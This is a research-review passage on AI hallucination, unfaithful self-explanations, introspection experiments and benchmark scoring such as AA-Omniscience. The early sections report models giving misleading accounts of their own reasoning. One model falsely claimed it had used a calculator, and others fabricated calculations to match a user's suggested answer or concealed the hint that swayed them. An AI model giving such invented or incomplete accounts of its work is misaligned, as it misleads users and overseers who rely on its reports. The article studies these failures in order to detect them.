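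When a model didn't mention a clue, the clue may sometimes have had no effect on its answer. Each question came with clues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the user half the time without any tailoring. The models matched the clues in 43–58% of cases, depending on the condition. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without a clue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also didn't test the leading closed models.

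Explanations given after the answer can be much worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three of the models then chose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, up from about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The three named models have only 1.7 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

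A model's explanation may omit the expert because the computation that produces it never uses the information about the expert, or because it uses that information without naming it. Both could produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. In one of them, a direction in the activations closely tracked which option the expert had named, and altering it affected the explanation. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% as much effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to which option the expert had named. One model passed one of the tests, but the edits being compared differed in size. The experiments therefore leave both possibilities open.

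### Catching an invented reason

Proving that a model invented a reason is harder, because the researcher has to show that the stated cause played no part. One solution is to study choices that were made for no reason. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which random sampling picked one of ten options for a model. When researchers asked the model to explain the choice, it gave reasons that fitted whichever option had come up. In a control, they put both a choice and a reason for it into the model's context beforehand, and the model gave back the supplied reason, which suggests that it can report a reason when one is available.

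Lindsey and colleagues found two invented explanations when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a calculation it could not do directly, the cosine of 23,423. In one case the model said it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the tracing showed no sign of any calculation. In the other, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. On a problem the model could do, the square root of 0.64, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion therefore shows whether the model worked backwards from the suggested answer.

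In another test, researchers ask a model to edit a text so that its decision would change, then give it the edited text. If the decision stays the same, the model has misidentified what it relied on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models chose more effective edits. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons people give, but less likely to change the decision. An explanation's resemblance to human reasons is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, as it was for the carried 1.

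Wu also tested 15 models for choice blindness. Each model compared two texts and gave reasons for its preference, and Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. When the models' first replies gave only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its choice was still in the conversation. Some models had apparently caught the false claim by rereading their reasons. Six models caught it almost every time with or without reasons, but they may only have reread the texts more thoroughly.

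### What models can report about themselves

Models also have some accurate knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information its behaviour did not reveal. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

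Predicting an answer is also easier than explaining how the model produced it. A model might predict its behaviour by running much of the same computation on the hypothetical case. It could then correctly predict that it would answer 95 and still give a false account of how it reached that answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted known internal states into a model to test its reports about them. Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for "dust". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection and identified the concept before writing the word, because seeing the word in its own output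 could have revealed the injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength. The released Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Since then, other groups have found that this ability depends heavily on training and prompting:

- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines what happens when researchers reduce a model's tendency to refuse.
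- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, first gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.
- *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) covers a model trained specifically to report injections.

| Model | Condition | Success or detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ordinary version | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary version | 10.8% | 0% |
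| Gemma 3 27B | Refusal tendency reduced | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B | Ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Not given |
| Qwen 32B | After reading the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher |
| DeepSeek 7B | Before training | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | After training | 85% | 0 of 60 |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because some count only cases where the model names the concept, while others count any case where it notices an injection. The Qwen result shows that a denial can also be false. Activations in the model's middle layers carried clear signs of the injection even when it denied noticing one, but the signs weakened in the last layers.

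*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that an injection might just make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey had checked for this, though only in Opus 4.1, by asking it unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injections did not make it say yes more often.

A model might also detect that something is odd without being able to tell what or where it is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models detect injections far more reliably than they identify them, and cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. Models that also process images often report an injected concept as something visible in the picture, according to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). Pearson-Vogel's Qwen model did partly identify concepts. Its answers carried 1.05 of the about 3.2 bits of information needed to identify perfectly which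 of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

Even a correct report can contain invented details. When researchers injected the concept "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model named it correctly but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly". The experiment can verify that the model named the right concept, but not the details it added.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how models explain their actions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model answered that the word was intentional. Its answer must therefore have depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text, but the answer was still false because Lindsey had inserted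 the word.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) may help explain why some self-reports are accurate and others are not. For each word, the researchers identified the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Like natural language autoencoders, this lets them read activations without relying on the model's own account. Only a few dozen of these patterns are active at a time, accounting for less than a tenth of internal activity. When Claude silently chose a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

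Much of the model's processing does not depend on these patterns. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when told to continue the passage it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using different representations to name the language and to write in it. The reportable patterns can include intermediate results. When Claude worked out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" and then "seven" became active. If the procedures that connect such results are not among the reportable patterns, a model could accurately report the intermediate numbers and still invent the method. That would fit Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 + 59, although Anthropic does not apply the technique to that sum.

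## How to tell kinds of error apart and detect them

A model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, so researchers who want to know why an answer is wrong often ask the same question many times, or in many wordings, and compare the replies. Two research groups have built such tests for what both call "confabulations", but the tests detect nearly opposite sets of errors.

### Two definitions of confabulation

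*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In the paper's example, a model was asked the same question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes gave the right answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception.

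Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for confident wrong answers that no tested rephrasing corrects. "Persistent error" is a less confusing name for these. If some rephrasing does correct the answer, they call it a semantic illusion, after a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Phrasing-dependent error" is a plainer name. The test also varies the instructions and the sampling settings, so an answer that is right on some tries, like the one about sotorasib, is not a confabulation in this sense.

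| How the model replies | Confabulation by the 2024 definition? | Label under the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary, and some are right | Yes | Phrasing-dependent error |
| Answers vary, and none is right | Yes | Persistent error ("confabulation") |
| Same wrong answer each time, but a rephrasing corrects it | No | Phrasing-dependent error |
| Same wrong answer under every phrasing | No | Persistent error ("confabulation") |

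Both definitions cover answers that vary but are never right. Farquhar's team asked a Llama 2 model what the protein STARD10 does, and it gave four different answers, none of them right. If rephrasing the question had never produced the right answer, this would be a confabulation under both definitions. But the sotorasib answer counts only under the 2024 definition, and a misconception that the model always repeats counts only under the 2026 one.

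The definitions disagree because some concern how much a model's answers vary, while others concern whether the model can produce the right answer at all. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated errors by a model that lacks the answer from errors by a model that has it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documented cases in which a model had the right answer but gave a wrong one with high probability and little variation. *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by both certainty and knowledge. A method that detects variation therefore does not necessarily detect missing knowledge.

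### Measuring variation in meaning

Farquhar's team measures variation with semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The last step is to calculate

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group. This works about as well as using the model's own probabilities, and it needs no access to them.

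Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Belgian aspirin trial took place, and it answers 1994 five times, 1991 three times and 1988 twice. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the model gave ten different years, the semantic entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If it answered 1994 all ten times, there would be only one group, with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers to an easy question also score 0, so the method cannot distinguish a wrong answer that the model always gives from a fact it knows.

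In a longer reply, the method checks each claim separately. A language model splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer, such as "How many people took part in the trial?" The original model answers each question three times, and the method measures how well these answers agree with each other and with the claim. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 minor public figures. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 to check them did.

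The grouping step can go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when a television service launched, and it answered "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. A version that measured variation in exact wording rather than meaning averaged 0.691, and a simple probe of the model's activations averaged 0.687. The wrong answers included some consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not meant to find, so it presumably does better on arbitrary errors alone. The models were from 2023, had 7 to 70 billion weights,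 and were not trained to think before answering.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much the blind spot matters. They sampled 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they counted the error as repeating, and otherwise as varying. They then tested several detectors on each kind of error, using four models of 7 to 14 billion weights and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia. They trained the probes on one set and tested them on the other. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

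| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement that the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy had little chance of doing well on the repeating errors, because the researchers chose them for their lack of variation. Its score can fall below chance because some correct answers do vary. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative. Even the probes, which do not rely on repeated sampling, were less able to tell repeating errors from correct answers.

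Repeating errors are also unlikely to disappear as models grow. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeating ones, or slightly more. Repeating errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Sampling also missed confident errors in other experiments. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, for answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance (0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model). The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, because the way the model spread the last few per cent of probability still reflected some uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic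 entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

Thinking may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with thinking on or off using the same weights. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular answer a. For ten wrong answers split 5, 3 and 2, C is (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 0.31. If all ten are the same, C is 1. Turning thinking on raised C in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems). For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. C also rose when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong repeatedly both with and without thinking, so the rise did not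 happen just because thinking left only the hardest problems unsolved.

The models also made fewer errors with thinking, so a user may still be better off with it. But the remaining errors are more likely to agree with each other, and agreement counts as a sign of confidence under semantic entropy. Althoubi used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and it is unknown whether thinking has the same effect on invented dates and citations.

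### Asking a second model

One way to find repeating errors is to use a second model, which may not make the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a repeating error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore showed the question and answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining this probe with the first model's probe raised the scores for detecting repeating errors by around 5 to 10 points in most cases.

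Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer, which requires access only to the second model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses only the text that several models produce. It finds that combining disagreement between models with variation among one model's answers detects errors better than using that variation alone.

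Checking one model's answer against another's fails when both make the same mistake. Models train on overlapping text, so they may well all share a misconception that is common on the web. A second model is more useful for catching details that only the first has made up. If the first model invents a Belgian trial, the second would probably not give the same year and sample size, unless the first model's answer influenced its own.

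### The re-elicitation test

None of these detectors reveals whether the model could have answered correctly. To find out, Kim and colleagues take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again under many conditions. They combine up to 30 paraphrases, which add no hints, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They then label the question as follows:

- If at least one reply is right, it is a phrasing-dependent error.
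- If no reply is right but at least one admits doubt or declines to answer, the label is expressed uncertainty.
- If every reply is wrong and none admits doubt, it is a persistent error.

About ten paraphrases are enough to produce fairly stable labels. These labels agree with those from all 30 paraphrases at a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

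Most rephrasings do not fix a phrasing-dependent error. For the typical question with this label, Gemma 3 12B got 17% of the rephrasings right and Llama 3.1 8B got 13%. These errors are consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that rewording questions had no significant effect on recall. That study tested whether one style of wording was better on average, and a model's answer to a particular question can change with the wording even if no style is better overall.

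The researchers applied the test to trivia and other short factual questions, which the two models had to answer without documents. They labelled each question under two schemes, one with instructions that asked only for a short answer and one that added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving them only the original questions. The table shows the labels and the average results for the methods that look for signs of uncertainty. For detection, the average covers seven methods.

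| | Persistent | Phrasing-dependent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, short answers only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, short answers only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, short answers only | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

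Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of the total. So most of these errors had come from models that would give that answer under at least one condition but had been instructed only to supply an answer. This fits the earlier evidence that models have some internal sign of what they cannot recall and that scoring rules discourage them from using it.

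The drop is less reassuring than it looks because the labels apply to questions, not to individual replies. A question counts as "expressed uncertainty" if the model admits doubt once, even if its original reply was confident and wrong. For example, a model might confidently describe the Belgian trial but admit doubt if an instruction invites it to. The question would then not count as a hallucination, although the woman who asked about aspirin would have seen only the confident reply.

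The two kinds of confident error differ most clearly in how often the methods corrected them. Uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the phrasing-dependent errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a persistent error has already survived many attempts to elicit the right answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do not rephrase anything, such as those that alter the model's internal computation.

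Methods that supply outside information, which none of the rephrasings did, provide a less circular test. They corrected about 20% of persistent errors, much more than any other kind of method, but they still corrected phrasing-dependent errors more often. Looking something up helps only if the retrieved text contains the missing fact.

The evidence on detection is weaker. When the models could give only short answers, the seven methods missed about a third of both persistent and phrasing-dependent errors. When the models could say "I don't know", the methods missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining persistent errors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across methods. Those errors made up only 4% of errors. Errors that persist even when a model may abstain are plausibly the hardest to detect, but these figures don't firmly establish that.

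### Matching the signal to the error

Kim and colleagues also grouped the methods by where they look for uncertainty:

- Verbal signals, such as hedging in the reply, were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors, which contain no hedges.
- Semantic signals, which come from comparing the meanings of several answers, were best for correcting phrasing-dependent errors. If some of the answers are right, comparing them can bring out the right one.
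- Internal signals, which come from the model's activations, were the best of the three at detecting persistent errors, and they detected these better than phrasing-dependent ones.

Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group, so the ranking could change with a different selection of methods. It does agree with the results of Tan's group, in which probes lost much less accuracy than semantic entropy on errors that the model repeats. Ordinary users can't obtain the signals best suited to persistent errors. They can ask a chatbot again or ask another one, but they can't read its activations.

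The proportions in the table come from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so they are not reliable estimates for the leading models of 2026. Larger models store more facts, so a smaller share of their errors on well-known subjects might be persistent, but nobody has yet reported the re-elicitation test on a leading model.

### What a persistent error reveals about knowledge

Kim and colleagues warn that a model may have a fact even if no rephrasing tried so far elicits it, because a new paraphrase may always succeed where the others failed. They therefore treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of the model's reach. One right answer is enough to show that an error isn't persistent, so trying more paraphrases can lower this share but not raise it.

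An experiment with hints suggests that the true figure could be well below that limit. People struggling to recall a word can often do so after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue by starting a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so that the cue was never the whole answer. The cue corrected 40–50% of errors in 13 of 16 open-weight models, including models with 70 and 72 billion weights. A random first token made every model less accurate.

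The cue would not be a fair condition in the re-elicitation test, because it adds information. Knowing how a surname begins rules out most candidates, and a model might guess the rest of the name. But for most of the errors that the cue corrected, the model could also reach the right answer by reasoning, without a cue, in at least some attempts. That is better evidence that the facts were in the weights. Sok and colleagues did not label errors as persistent or phrasing-dependent, so the share of persistent errors that a cue would correct is unknown.

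Lucky guesses create the opposite problem. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings make 450 combinations, and one right answer among them is enough to label an error phrasing-dependent. If a model doesn't know which of four countries is correct but its guesses vary, it will almost certainly name the right one at least once. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints, but the model could still have guessed correctly. The upper limit therefore applies to facts that rephrasing fails to elicit, and it may leave out some facts that the model lacks.

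### Sorting errors by their text

Other researchers have tried to classify an error from the wording of a single reply. *The Character of Confabulation*, the conference abstract that adapts Kopelman's clinical types, labels confident, elaborate inventions "spontaneous" and briefer wrong answers "provoked". It estimates confidence from the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

The test used one model, with 1.5 billion weights. With thinking on, it gave "spontaneous" confabulations in response to 29% of the questions and "provoked" ones in response to 37%. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with hand labels for 50 of the answers (a kappa of 0.71), which supports using them to describe style. This agreement does not show that the two types have different causes or need different remedies, and such differences are the main reason for distinguishing persistent errors from phrasing-dependent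 ones.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) examined whether false answers can be detected from their text. Many tests of detectors use false answers that a language model wrote on request, and these may be unusually easy to spot. Marín instead had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory, on subjects from tax to programming, and matched each invented answer with a correct one of similar length. A program then converted the texts into vectors and checked whether the correct answer was closer to the question than the invented one, a test that random guessing would pass half the time.

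The method picked the correct answer in 69–78% of the human-written pairs, depending on the program that produced the vectors. It did about as well, at 73–76%, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same 212 questions. On HaluEval, a widely used set of false answers written by ChatGPT, it succeeded in 88–97% of cases. The high HaluEval scores are therefore more likely to come from something particular to that set than from machine authorship in general, although Marín attributes them to traces that a model leaves when asked to write falsehoods. Under either explanation, a detector's score on HaluEval is a poor predictor of how well it will work elsewhere.

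The method did worst when an invented answer kept a standard template and changed only the details, as in an explanation of a programming command. It succeeded 57% of the time on these answers. On answers about how things in the world work, it succeeded 88% of the time. An invented description of gene editing, for example, used terms from protein folding, which moved it away from the correct answer. On TruthfulQA, the false answers tended to be closer to the questions than the true ones were, so the method scored below chance.

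One person wrote all the human answers, so they may reflect that person's habits. A real detector would also have no correct answer for comparison. Still, the weakness with templates matters for fabricated citations because they follow the same standard form as real ones.

### Classifying one wrong answer

Together, the tests can classify a single error. Suppose someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and it replies "The Stone Roses" (the replies here are invented).

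1. Check the reply against a reliable source. The right answer is Oasis, and the model expressed no doubt, so this is a confident error.
2. Write about ten paraphrases that add no clues. "Which well-known group made its live debut at the Boardwalk?" is acceptable, but mentioning the Gallagher brothers is not. Ask each one at a low temperature, with and without permission to say "I don't know".
3. Apply the labels in order. If two paraphrases produce "Oasis", the error is phrasing-dependent. If none does but one produces "I don't know", the label is expressed uncertainty. If the model confidently names the wrong band every time, the error is persistent.
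4. Check for luck by repeating the paraphrases that worked, at a higher temperature. If the model keeps answering "Oasis", it probably has the fact. If it names a different Manchester band each time, the right answer was probably a guess.
5. Ask the original question ten times and calculate the semantic entropy. Eight replies of "The Stone Roses" and two of "Happy Mondays" give 0.50 nats, so a detector that did not know the answer would have had some warning. Ten replies of "The Stone Roses" give 0, and finding the error would take a probe, a second model or a source.
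6. If the error is persistent, turn thinking on, or give the model the encyclopaedia passage up to the point where the band's name should appear. If either produces "Oasis", the model has probably encoded the fact but cannot recall it unaided. If neither does, the model most likely needs to look it up.

The procedure works only if the question has an answer. Rephrasing can't recover the sample size of the Belgian trial, because the trial doesn't exist. At best, a rephrased question will get the reply "I don't know of any such trial."

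## How often models fabricate, in tests and in use

On one widely used test, the "hallucination rates" of leading models in December 2026 range from 4% to about 57%, and the model near 57% has the best overall score. Readers need to know the formula for these rates to interpret them.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, introduced the test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *AA-Omniscience*. The first version had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one document's wording. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage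 in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date the documentation for a version of Python was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

Every question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The model is told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply saying that the model can't be certain without a source counts as not attempted. Grading is strict for identifiers, so "1.5" is incorrect if the software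 version is 1.5.0. The incorrect answers therefore include some that are only imprecise, and probably some common misconceptions, as well as fabrications.

If a model gives c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers and abstains on a questions, the three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the total, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme.

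The table applies the formulas to two invented models that each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 10/20 = 50% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Net score | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 10/90 = 11% | 20/40 = 50% |

Model B has half the hallucination rate of model A but gives twice as many wrong answers. Of the 80 questions that B doesn't answer correctly, it gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, which makes 20 wrong answers. A fails to answer only 20 correctly and gets half of those wrong, which makes 10. The bottom row, which is not one of the benchmark's measures, matters most to someone who has just received a confident answer. It shows the share of each model's answers that are wrong, which is about one in nine for A and half for B.

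The net score ranks these two models sensibly, but a program that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Even the real model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25, while a program that always declined would still score 0.

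### Scores from November 2025 to December 2026

In the first results, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows four of the models tested. The shares of wrong answers, and all the net scores except the first, are estimates based on the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
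| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | Just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | About −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku resembles the invented model B. It had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku, but it got about half of all the questions wrong. Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower.

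Artificial Analysis reports that the best score on these questions later rose to 33, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so comparing old scores with new ones probably understates how much models have improved.

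Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, leaving about nine that the model declined or answered only in part. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. These figures are for the setting that allows the most thinking. Two settings lower, accuracy is 77% and the net score is 64, which implies about 13 wrong answers, so the extra thinking raised accuracy without adding wrong answers.

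Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier, gave 31 wrong answers per hundred questions and had a hallucination rate of 48%. The current leader gives fewer than half as many wrong answers, on a harder set of questions, but its hallucination rate is 57%.

Both can happen at once because learning new facts shrinks the hallucination rate's denominator. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine questions it leaves unanswered, and nothing else changed. It would then have 84 right answers, 12 wrong ones and four unanswered questions. Its net score would rise to 72, and no user would be worse off, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%. Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. The five new answers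 would add 0.5 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.9 for hallucination, so the index would fall.

The hallucination rate is still useful alongside accuracy, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Fable 5.2 does so more than half the time, despite instructions that admitting ignorance is better. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, do so only about 4% of the time. Their net scores are at most 64, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a score of 64 or less means an accuracy of at most about 65%. They therefore answer at least 13 or so fewer questions per hundred correctly than Fable 5.2, but give at least eight fewer wrong answers.

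The better model depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The table recalculates the net score with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, which suit cases where a model should answer only if it is at least 50%, 75% or 90% confident. It compares Fable 5.2 with two hypothetical models that have Gemini 4's hallucination rate, one at the 65% ceiling and one at 50%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | 4% rate, 65% accuracy | 4% rate, 50% accuracy |
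|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 64 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 61 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 52 | 32 |

At a penalty of 3, even the model that knows only half the answers scores slightly higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might abstain more often if the instructions stated a higher penalty, as the models in the *Nature* experiment generally did.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion weights, has a rate of 8%, the next lowest after Gemini 4's. It would probably decline to answer an obscure question, which is safe but not much use without a search engine.

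### More knowledge or more abstention

Anthropic's Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on accuracy and overall score but ranked only 15th on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the model's release.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar tendency to answer. One of them, 100Q-Hard, is a set of difficult factual questions written by people. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model got 60.1% of them right, expressed uncertainty about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. Its score was well above the 41% of the older Opus 4.6, but when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about twice as often as it expressed uncertainty.

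In September 2026, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. (Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards.) Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more right answers, but its wrong answers increased by more, so its net score fell slightly.

From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2, by contrast, right answers more than doubled and wrong answers fell, so the change was mostly an increase in knowledge.

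### Other questions, longer answers and supplied documents

AA-Omniscience has limits that other tests partly make up for. Its questions are all in English, and many of its sources come from the United States and Britain. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could favour models from the same family.

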